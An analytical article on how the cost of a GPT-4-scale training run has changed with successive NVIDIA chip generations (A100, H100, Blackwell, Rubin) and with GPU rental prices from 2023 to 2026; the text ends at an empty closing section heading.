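# Falling GPU costs and whether start-ups can train GPT-4-level models

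## GPT-4's training run and how its cost is counted

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The American company OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, when no other company had publicly shown a model as capable. Training used tens of thousands of specialised chips for about three months, and the computing cost tens of millions of dollars. By July 2023 analysts were estimating that repeating the run on newer chips would cost about a third as much, which made it easy to expect that start-ups would soon train similar models. Judging that expectation requires knowing what the run consumed and what its quoted cost covers, and both are less certain than the commonly cited round figures suggest.

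### Computation, chips and hours

Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and the model makes a prediction for each token (the forward pass). A second calculation, the backward pass, works out how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. Each multiplication or addition in these passes is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the run's total is the training compute.

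The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. Their speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on the A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020 and which can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run turns into useful model arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put it at 20% to 60% for language models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. A GPU-hour is one accelerator working for one hour, and it is the unit in which cloud companies rent computing.

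Two formulas connect these quantities. The first needs only a description of the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from counting operations. A forward pass takes about two per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and a backward pass takes about four. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the parameters. Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but they found that this made a difference of only about 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

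The second formula turns computation into money:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

The division gives the chip time the run needs, which must be converted to hours to apply the hourly price. In reverse, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation gives the training compute. The European Commission (2025) accepts either route from companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act, and allows an error of 30%.

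For a sense of scale, the main phase of training *EngGPT2* (2026), a modest language model, took 235,000 A100-hours at 21% utilisation. That is about 65.5 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, or 5.5×10^22 FLOP in all. Later phases brought the total to about 250,000 GPU-hours, which cost €500,000 at €2 per hour.

### The leaked figures

OpenAI published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Fortune (2023) quoted a computer scientist's complaint that the 98-page paper introducing the model disclosed nothing about its training data. The most widely used figures come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* by Patel and Wong (2023), two analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article was for paying subscribers, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported that its details soon spread on Twitter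 and Pastebin. Wall Street News' *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023) carried a translation. OpenAI has not confirmed any of the details.

According to the leak, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that all tokens share, for a total of roughly 1.8 trillion. Each token uses two experts and the shared part, or about 280 billion active parameters. OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, counting two passes over the text and four over the code. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 2.18×10^25 FLOP. The leaked figure is 2.15×10^25, a difference that rounding explains. GPT-4 therefore took nearly 400 times the computation of *EngGPT2*'s main phase.

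According to the leak, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, and the run cost $63 million if an A100-hour cost OpenAI about $1. Running 25,000 chips for that long takes 54 to 60 million GPU-hours, so at $1 an hour the cost should have been slightly lower, at $54 million to $60 million. Dividing the computation by the chips' effective speed gives almost the same range of GPU-hours, and *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses the midpoint, 57 million. A cost of $63 million would require a run of 105 days or utilisation of about 30%.

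The gap is small. A bigger problem is that the leak may contain few independent facts. The first formula gives the leak's operation count from its parameters and tokens, and the utilisation range follows almost exactly from the operation count, the number of chips and the number of days. The analysts may well have calculated both figures, in which case their agreement confirms very little. A later SemiAnalysis article kept the 2.15×10^25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s. That implies utilisation of 40% to 44% and lowers the bill to between $43 million and $48 million at $1 per A100-hour. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the duration, and labels its estimate "low-precision".

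The hourly price is even less certain. SemiAnalysis assumed that OpenAI paid $1 per A100-hour. Six months earlier, its *The AI Brick Wall* had used $1.50 in worked examples, and at that price 54 to 60 million GPU-hours cost $81 million to $90 million. Renting chips for GPT-4's final run would probably have cost between $45 million and $90 million, with $63 million as a convenient middle value. The amount of computation, about 2×10^25 FLOP, is a steadier figure than the cost.

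The leak also includes reasons for the low utilisation, which matter to anyone who wants to repeat the run. According to Wall Street News, OpenAI split the arithmetic within each layer of the model across eight chips and divided the stack of layers into 15 successive stages, so one copy of the model took up 120 chips. Each chip held about 30 gigabytes of parameters, though many of the A100s probably had only 40 gigabytes of memory. Chips in one stage sat idle while waiting for another. All the copies had to keep combining their results over a network that was probably slow in places, and after a hardware failure the run had to restart from its last saved state.

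These troubles come from using so many chips at once, but a developer cannot avoid them by using fewer chips for longer. The formula gives the same cost for 25,000 chips over 95 days as for 1,000 chips over six and a half years, and a company with competitors cannot wait that long. A developer therefore needs many thousands of well-connected chips at the same time, which are harder to obtain than the same number of GPU-hours on fewer chips over a longer period.

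### Four prices for one run

Besides the $63 million, published costs for GPT-4 include $40 million, more than $100 million, $500 million and $800 million. The figures differ mostly because people count different things.

The lowest figure is an amortised cost, the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the purchase price, and its published inputs allow a rough reconstruction for GPT-4. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and including the network between servers multiplies it by a further 1.23, for a total of about $31,000 per chip. For 25,000 chips, that comes to roughly $770 million, close to the paper's figure of $800 million for buying the whole cluster.

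Cottier and colleagues then assume that hardware loses value at the pace at which newer chips improve, about 28% a year. By the spring of 2022, when the run must have begun, a $31,000 chip was worth some $17,000. The run's 57 million GPU-hours equal 6,500 years on a single chip. In the straight-line version of their formula, each of those years uses up about 32% of the chip's value, which brings the total to around $37 million. Electricity averages 9% of such totals across the models they studied, and adding it gives the published $40 million. They consider their estimates for GPU-trained models accurate to within a factor of three or four.

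Rental prices give higher figures, about twice as high on average in the same study, because a cloud company's price must cover buildings, staff, idle hours and profit. The study treats the amortised figure as more accurate for leading developers, who mostly own their chips or have private agreements for them. The two methods could be checked against known costs for only two models, and the results were mixed. For OPT-175B, a Meta model from 2022, the training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a publicly funded model, the likely cost of about $1.2 million fell between the two estimates, nearer the amortised one.

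*Report on frontier model training*, an independent analysis from 2023, argues that neither method measures what a developer must actually spend. It counts all the hardware plus a year or less of running expenses, which comes to about half a billion dollars for GPT-4. Its hardware estimate is lower than $800 million largely because it assumes that GPUs make up 70% of a cluster's cost, while the other study's factors imply about half. It objects to the rental figure because the low hourly rates behind it require commitments of several years, more like a mortgage than a rental. The arithmetic supports this. A three-year contract for 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour comes to about $657 million, so a developer with no other use for the chips would pay more than ten times the quoted price of the run.

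One reader objected that charging the chips' whole price to GPT-4 overstates what GPT-4 consumed, because developers can use the same chips after the run to train the next model or serve customers. The report's author replied that this accounting choice was probably the one they felt least sure of. I think both are right about different questions, and the report's question is how much capital somebody has to put at risk before the run can start. The developer need not supply that capital, because a start-up can rent from a cloud company that already owns the cluster, if that company will rent it thousands of chips for a few months at a tolerable rate.

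OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million to train, according to Meyer's (2024) Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Altman did not break the sum down. His figure may be consistent with the leaked figure of $63 million, which covers only the final training run, defined by Epoch AI as the run that directly produced the released version. The leaked figure excludes experiments, failed runs, data, later tuning and staff.

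For a start-up that rents its chips, the starting point is the rental cost of the final run, at whatever rate it can get without a commitment it cannot afford. The $40 million figure is the cost to a company that owns its chips, so it understates what the start-up would pay.

### Same computation or same capability

"A GPT-4-level model" can mean two things. A GPT-4-scale model took about as much computation to train as GPT-4, roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. A GPT-4-capable model performs about as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023, regardless of the computation used to train it. In early 2023, GPT-4 was the only known example of either, so the distinction mattered little.

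Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to a model's capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. Some evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimated models' training compute from their test scores and then checked the estimates against known values. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was trained with 1.0×10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's total, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6×10^24. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with 7.9×10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was nearly twice that. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither case proves much alone. Still, anyone who infers a model's training compute from its performance, or the reverse, can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

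A GPT-4-scale run uses a fixed number of operations, the numerator in the cost formula, so its price can fall only if chips get faster, developers use them better, or an hour of chip time gets cheaper. For a GPT-4-capable model, better methods also reduce the number of operations, and the savings multiply. If hardware cuts the cost of each operation to a third and better methods need a fifth of the operations, the cost falls fifteenfold. Both definitions stay at GPT-4's level while the frontier, the most capable models at a given date, moves ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP to train, more than twenty times GPT-4's computation.

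The right meaning of "GPT-4-level" depends on the purpose. A start-up selling a product cares about capability and would prefer to reach it with less computation. The EU's AI Act uses scale, presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. Erben and colleagues caution that a fixed threshold becomes a poor guide to any particular level of capability as methods improve.

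The forecasts of 2023 mixed capability with training compute. Patel and Wong expected a list of companies, including the start-ups Inflection and Character, to have models at least as capable as GPT-4 "in the near term". In the translation that Wall Street News printed, they also predicted that by the end of 2023 many companies would have enough computing to train models of comparable scale. A company could match GPT-4's capability without ever assembling 2×10^25 FLOP, or assemble that much and still end up with a worse model.

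## What the H100 and later chips save on each run

NVIDIA launched the H100, the successor to the A100, in September 2022, a month after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Ten months later, according to Wall Street News, SemiAnalysis estimated that about 8,192 H100s could complete the same run in about 55 days for $21.5 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. That is roughly a third of the $63 million SemiAnalysis gave for the original run. It also expected nine companies to own more than 8,192 H100s, enough for such a run, by the end of 2023.

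### Two sources of the saving

The multiplication holds up. Running 8,192 chips for 55 days takes 10.8 million GPU-hours, which cost $21.6 million at $2. Dividing GPT-4's 2.15×10^25 FLOP by that chip time gives the speed each H100 would have to sustain:

2.15×10^25 FLOP ÷ (8,192 chips × 55 days × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 5.5×10^14 FLOP/s

The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Each chip would therefore have to do useful work at an average of 56% of that peak over the whole run, including any time lost to failures. OpenAI reportedly got 32% to 36% from its A100s.

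Part of the saving comes from the chip itself. An H100's peak speed is 3.2 times an A100's, and SemiAnalysis priced it at twice as much per hour, so a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much peak speed. The rest comes from raising utilisation about 1.65 times, from about 34% to 56%. Together, these cut the cost about 2.6-fold. The drop from $63 million to $21.5 million is slightly larger, at 2.9-fold, because $63 million is about $6 million more than the A100 run's 57 million GPU-hours would cost at $1 each.

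A developer gets the first saving simply by renting the newer chip at the quoted price. The second depends on software, on the network and on the developer's own engineers. If they did no better than OpenAI had done on A100s, the run would cost $36 million, and about two-fifths of the forecast saving would disappear:

| H100 utilisation (16-bit) | GPU-hours | Days on 8,192 chips | Cost at $2 an hour | Saving against 57 million A100-hours at $1 |
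|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 17.8 million | 90 | $36 million | 1.6-fold |
| 40% | 15.1 million | 77 | $30 million | 1.9-fold |
| 56% | 10.8 million | 55 | $21.6 million | 2.6-fold |

There were reasons to expect some improvement in utilisation. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the A100s that OpenAI probably used, so a developer could split the model into fewer successive stages and leave fewer chips idle. A cluster a third the size of OpenAI's would also have fewer failures and fewer copies of the model to synchronise. Patel and Wong noted that NVIDIA keeps improving its low-level software over a chip's lifetime, which raises utilisation on hardware its customers already have.

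But a faster chip is also harder to use fully. The H100's arithmetic is more than three times as fast as the A100's, while its memory delivers data only about twice as fast, so the arithmetic units can easily sit idle until data arrives. Without better software, utilisation could well have fallen.

### Fewer bits per number

A developer can also reach 5.5×10^14 FLOP/s by using shorter numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but it needs simpler circuits and less data movement. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak, so a utilisation of only 28% would match the 2023 estimate.

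An 8-bit format can represent few values, so it has to trade range against precision. The H100 has two such formats. One uses four bits for the exponent, which sets a number's rough size, and three for the fraction, which sets its finer digits. The other uses five and two, so it covers a wider range less precisely. Software also multiplies groups of numbers by a common scaling factor so that they don't overflow or round to zero.

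Even so, 8-bit numbers are too coarse for some of the work. In the more precise 8-bit format, the next value above 1 is 1.125. Training changes each parameter in tiny steps, and rounding would erase most of these changes if the only stored copy of the parameter were in 8 bits. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy and use 8-bit numbers for the large multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic. Other parts of training have been slower to switch to 8 bits. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that mixture-of-experts models had traditionally used 16-bit numbers for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, and that its engineers had developed an 8-bit method for it.

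Doubling the peak speed doesn't double the speed of training, either, because the remaining 16-bit work takes as long as before, and so does much of the waiting for memory and other chips. Rounding errors may also make a run unstable or the resulting model slightly worse, and the developer might not discover this until it has spent much of the budget. A start-up with money for only one large run therefore had good reason in 2023 to plan on 16-bit arithmetic.

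Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that NVIDIA used to double its headline speeds by counting a mode in which half of the values in a calculation are zero. Programmers mostly ignored the mode because forcing so many values to zero made models less accurate, so the peak speeds used here leave it out.

### What H100s achieved in tests

Measurements that could test the 56% assumption came two years later, when *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported tests on one of NVIDIA's own H100 clusters. In one series, 128 chips trained a model with the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, using successive versions of NVIDIA's software. With the chips unchanged, utilisation rose between January and December 2024 from 34% to 54% in 16-bit arithmetic, and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit.

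In January 2024, 16-bit training on H100s had the same utilisation as GPT-4's run on A100s, and a GPT-4-scale run at that rate would have cost $36 million. NVIDIA's software did not come close to the 56% utilisation that SemiAnalysis's estimate needed until the end of the year. In 8-bit training, utilisation was already 29.5%, slightly more than the estimate needed, and the run would have cost about $20 million at $2 an hour. A developer willing to train in 8 bits could therefore realistically have matched SemiAnalysis's price within months, while one that stayed with 16 bits had to wait more than a year.

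In January 2024, 8-bit training of the GPT-3 design was 1.7 times as fast as 16-bit training. By December, it was only about 1.5 times as fast because the 16-bit software had improved more.

These tests used only 128 chips, but larger tests gave similar results. Patel and Nishball also found that utilisation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed near 54% in 16-bit and 43% in 8-bit as the cluster grew from 576 chips to 2,304. On a smaller Llama model, 8-bit utilisation fell from 38.1% on 64 chips to 35.5% on 2,048, while 16-bit utilisation hardly changed.

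They put the cost of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining, the main phase in which the model reads 15 trillion tokens, at $29.1 million. This assumes an owner's cost of $1.42 per GPU-hour, which covers hardware and running expenses but no profit for a cloud company. By the six-operations formula, the pretraining takes 3.6×10^25 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much as GPT-4. Scaled down to GPT-4's computation, the run would take 12.1 million GPU-hours and cost an owner about $17 million. At the $2 rental price SemiAnalysis used in 2023, it would cost $24 million, only about a tenth more than the 2023 estimate.

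Meta reached 41% utilisation when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. At that rate, a GPT-4-scale run takes 14.7 million GPU-hours, or about $29 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A start-up could hardly count on doing better than Meta's experienced engineers in its first large run, although it could use fewer chips.

The model's design matters too. The Llama models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, which also requires chips to send tokens to one another to reach different experts, so a slow network does more harm. Patel and Nishball mention an older type of H100 cluster at Google's cloud business that had 10% lower utilisation than average on a dense Llama model but 15% to 20% lower on a mixture of experts. They concluded that customers should pay correspondingly less for it, so training on the GPUs with the lowest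 hourly price isn't always cheapest.

At $2 an hour, these results imply a cost of $24 million to $29 million for 16-bit training, about half to three-fifths less than the A100 run. In the 8-bit result for Llama 3.1 405B, utilisation is 43% and each chip does 8.5×10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a GPT-4-scale run takes 7 million GPU-hours and would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, well below SemiAnalysis's forecast.

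### Blackwell: faster chips that cost more to own

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, came into use in 2025. Its main product for large training runs is the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which copper cables join 72 GPUs closely enough for software to treat them almost as one machine. Patel and Nishball estimated that a large cloud company paid about $3.9 million per rack, including its share of the network and storage, or $54,000 per chip. The equivalent for an H100 was about $31,000. A GB200 chip also draws 1,200 watts, against 700 for an H100. Including running expenses, they found that a GB200 cost its owner about 1.6 times as much as an H100.

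A GB200 therefore saves money only if it trains more than 1.6 times as fast. Most public evidence on this comes from MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, a set of industry tests of how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Chip makers and cloud companies enter their own systems and tune them carefully, so the results are closer to a system's best performance than to what an ordinary customer gets.

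In the June 2025 round, 512 GB200 chips finished the Llama 3.1 405B test in 121 minutes, while 512 chips of the H100's generation took 269. NVIDIA reported that the GB200 was 2.2 times as fast. At 1.6 times the cost, the GB200 did the same training for about 27% less.

Larger gains came with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can multiply directly but H100s cannot. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so NVIDIA's format gives each group of 16 numbers its own scaling factor. In the next round, this format raised the GB200's advantage over the best 8-bit results from the H100's generation to as much as 3.2-fold. The upgraded GB300 reached 4.2-fold.

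The GB300's extra speed also costs more. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, put the owner's cost in July 2026 at $1.84 an hour for a GB200 and $2.36 for a GB300, or 28% more. Combining these figures with the earlier factor of 1.6 gives a rough comparison:

| Chip and number format | Training speed per chip (H100 in 8-bit = 1) | Owner's cost per hour (H100 = 1) | Cost of the same training (H100 = 1) |
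|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 8-bit | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 4.2 | about 2.05 | 0.49 |

On this test, the GB300 finishes sooner than the GB200 for about the same money. NVIDIA used public rental prices to reach a similar figure for the GB200, "almost 2x" the training per dollar of an H100, although MLCommons does not verify claims about cost. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in the June 2026 round, which would make the GB300 the cheaper of the two on the tests that favour it most.

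A start-up's gain from 4-bit training is less certain. NVIDIA found it up to 1.4 times as fast as 8-bit on the GB200. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports a gain of only 13% on a small Llama model, but its table shows 4-bit as slower, at 99 minutes against 86 for 8-bit, probably because the columns are swapped. The 4-bit entries in MLPerf reached the required quality, but they trained for only minutes or hours. Rounding errors that are harmless over that time might still matter in a two-month run.

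Short tests also show little about how often the machines break down. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had completed a large-scale training run on GB200 racks, and that even the most advanced operators were not ready to try. The copper connections between the chips still failed after long acceptance tests, and engineers lacked good tools for finding the fault. Chu and colleagues add that cables inside the racks' computing trays were the main point of failure during assembly.

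Breakdowns can cancel the saving, because the owner pays for a rack whether it works or not. If a GB200 trains 2.2 times as fast as an H100 and costs 1.6 times as much, it loses its whole advantage once failures cut its working time to 27% below an H100's. A start-up short of experienced engineers would have been wise to rent H100s in 2025, even though the GB200 looked cheaper before counting breakdowns.

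Patel and Nishball expected both the software and the reliability to improve, and results from 2026 show that the software has. NVIDIA's engineers raised the GB300's useful speed on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture of experts from China's DeepSeek, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s in three months without changing the hardware. One gain of 8% came from better overlap between communication and arithmetic. Another 4% came from dividing the work more evenly between the model's stages, which reduced the kind of waiting that had lowered GPT-4's utilisation. In June 2026, cloud companies also tested clusters of up to 8,192 Blackwell chips, the same number of chips SemiAnalysis had proposed for GPT-4, although their DeepSeek-V3 test took only two minutes.

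### Rubin: a saving that depends on the model

Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is the newest GPU generation NVIDIA sells. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). NVIDIA has kept the 72-chip rack but removed the cables from its computing trays. Ibarra and colleagues put the owner's cost at $3.57 per GPU-hour, about 1.5 times the GB300's and nearly twice the GB200's.

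Rubin first appeared in MLPerf results in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s. On the other six tests, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per chip. Rubin also costs about 1.5 times as much, so training DeepSeek-V3 on it is about a fifth cheaper, while the other tests cost roughly the same on either chip.

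The balance may improve with Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues note that it can run the low-level programs engineers wrote for Blackwell, whereas Blackwell could not run those written for the H100. Developers can therefore start sooner, and tuning for the new chip should add speed later. Ibarra and colleagues also report far larger gains per dollar, up to fivefold over the GB300, but these are for running a finished model at very high speed and have little bearing on the cost of training.

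Rubin improves on the GB200 mostly in low-precision arithmetic. According to Chu and colleagues, its peak speed is about 3.5 times the GB200's in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but only 1.6 times in 16-bit. Since a Rubin chip costs nearly twice as much to own, a developer training in 16-bit would probably pay more for the same run on Rubin than on the GB200.

At these speeds, the cost formula gives rough prices for 2.15×10^25 FLOP. The H100 and GB200 rows use results for dense Llama models in 8-bit arithmetic, including NVIDIA's best figure of 1,960 trillion FLOP/s for the GB200. The other two rows use DeepSeek-V3, which is closer to GPT-4's reported design. The Rubin row applies the chip's speed advantage in the November test to the GB300's June speed.

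| Chip | Model in the test | GPU-hours for a GPT-4-scale run | Owner's cost per hour | Owner's cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.0 million | $1.42 | $10 million |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0 million | $1.84 | $5.6 million |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.6 million | $2.36 | $8.6 million |
| Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 million | $3.57 | $6.7 million |

The GB200's run is the cheapest partly because its figure is based on an easier model, so its cost can't be compared directly with those of the GB300 or Rubin. The hourly costs also come from different dates. If the GB200 cost 1.6 times as much per hour as the H100, as it did in 2025, its run would cost $6.9 million. All the speeds come from benchmarks. Meta's real run reached about three-quarters of the Llama benchmark's utilisation, and a similar shortfall would raise every cost in the table by about a third.

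Hardware prices are another uncertainty. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an investor's analysis, cites reported prices of $2.8 million to $3.4 million for a GB200 rack and $6 million to $6.5 million for a GB300 rack. At those prices, the GB300 would cost about twice as much to buy, which is hard to reconcile with an hourly cost only 28% higher. A buyer who paid that much would spend well over $8.6 million on the run.

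Even with generous allowances for all this, the cost of a GPT-4-scale run to a company that owns its chips had fallen to about $6 million to $15 million by late 2026. The closest equivalent for the original run is the $40 million amortised cost from Cottier and colleagues. A start-up that rents also pays the cloud company's margin, and rental prices have not simply followed the cost of ownership.

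### The long-run trend

Chips had been getting cheaper in this way long before GPT-4. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, an improvement of about 41% a year. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used, 28% a year, implies almost the same pace, since at that rate a chip loses half its value in 2.1 years.

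About four and a half years separate the spring of 2022, when GPT-4's training run was under way, from late 2026. If price-performance doubled every two years, it would improve nearly fivefold over that time, and the cost of the run would fall from $40 million to a little over $8 million. The estimates for the newest chips fall on both sides of that figure. The $40 million could be wrong by a factor of three or four, so the agreement is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the cost of a fixed amount of training has moved far from the older trend.

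In recent generations, however, much of the improvement has come from shorter number formats. Pilz and colleagues treat these as an addition to the two-year doubling, worth up to a further factor of ten. At a constant 16 bits, a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much peak speed on the H100 as on the A100, and about 1.6 times as much again on the GB200. On Rubin it bought almost a fifth less than on the GB200. Peak 16-bit speed per dollar therefore only about doubled between the A100's launch in 2020 and Rubin's in 2026, when the old trend would have given a factor of eight.

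The weak savings are probably partly temporary, because new chips are expensive at first and a GB200 costs less to own now than it did in 2025. But developers have already gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and begun to use 4-bit, which allows only 16 values and leaves little room to go lower. Future savings on a GPT-4-scale run will have to come more from cheaper hardware and higher utilisation. Hardware may not get cheaper soon, since Shilov reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for its next financial year.

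## What it costs to rent the chips, 2023 to 2026

When a cloud company's chip costs fall, a start-up that rents from it benefits only if the company lowers its prices. For about two years after the 2023 forecast, competition between cloud companies lowered H100 rents. Rents rose again in 2026, and by October the training run that SemiAnalysis had priced at $21.5 million cost about $30 million.

### Posted, contract and transaction prices

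Hyperscalers and neoclouds rent out most H100s. Hyperscalers are very large general-purpose clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, and neoclouds are smaller companies whose main business is GPUs. The hourly price for the same chip can vary considerably depending on what the customer commits to.

On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop renting at any time. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers rarely change this price. They cut it when too many chips are idle and raise it when they have none left, so it stays flat for months and then jumps. Interruptible or "spot" rentals let the provider take the chips back at short notice, which is awkward for a training run that needs all of them at once.

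Most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts lasting from three months to five years. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and publishes the range covering the middle half of their prices. Transaction indexes average the rents customers actually paid.

These measures can move separately. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from many clouds with survey results and gives hyperscalers extra weight. Between January and March 2026, this index fell from $2.82 to $2.80 for an H100, even though the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose by about a third and on-demand chips sold out.

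Renting under a longer commitment is usually cheaper per hour, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were paying extra to secure future supply. S&P Global began publishing daily GPU prices in December, with separate on-demand and interruptible rental prices for each of four NVIDIA chips (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*).

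### From the 2023 shortage to the low of October 2025

The one-year contract price is the most useful series for a start-up, since smaller AI developers mostly sign for one to three years. SemiAnalysis's record of it goes back to the first half of 2023. The table multiplies this price by the 10.8 million GPU-hours in the 2023 forecast, leaving out any contract hours the training run doesn't need.

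| Period | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour | Cost of 10.8 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $29–36 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $27–33 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $21–23 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $16–21 million |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $16–22 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $22–29 million |
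| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $23–29 million |

The forecast was already too low for a start-up when it was published. It assumed $2 an hour, when even the cheaper one-year contracts cost $2.65. The $2 may have been a price for a longer commitment or a very large customer, but one-year contracts did not fall to that price until the last quarter of 2024. At the composite index's late-2023 price of $6.62 an hour, the run would have cost $71 million, more than GPT-4's original run on A100s.

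Rents then fell because providers had plenty of chips and competed hard to rent them out before newer ones arrived. The midpoint of the contract range dropped from just under $3 in the second half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 24% a year. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at a similar rate, 28% a year, so for two years rents roughly followed the long-run trend.

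At $1.70 an hour, the run cost $18 million, less than the forecast. But that price was only about a fifth above the $1.42 an hour that an H100 cost its owner, so providers had little room to cut prices further.

### Why rents rose again

Demand for H100s held firm in late 2025, although most people in the market had expected rental prices to keep falling once Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to inference, which means running finished models for users, and to the spread of open-weight models, which any company can run on rented chips.

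AI agents added to the demand for chips. They work through a task in many steps and call the model at each one, so they use far more computing than a single answer in a chat. SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a popular coding agent, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. New AI start-ups with fresh capital were also looking for chips, so start-ups were competing partly with one another.

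Supply tightened at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return had shrunk. Large AI developers renewed their leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

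By March the one-year price was $2.35, almost 40% above its low, and the run cost $25 million. Chips were also scarce. The forecast run needs 8,192 of them, but when SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out completely, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but others saw the same turn. Carmen Li, who runs a rival index company, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell for all chips in 2025 and that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January 2026. The investor Tunguz found that the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring on an index from the computing marketplace Ornn. Tunguz also found that the jumps coincided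 with releases of new AI models. That fits the view that demand drove the rise, although major releases are so frequent that some jumps would fall near one by chance.

### The H100 run at late-2026 prices

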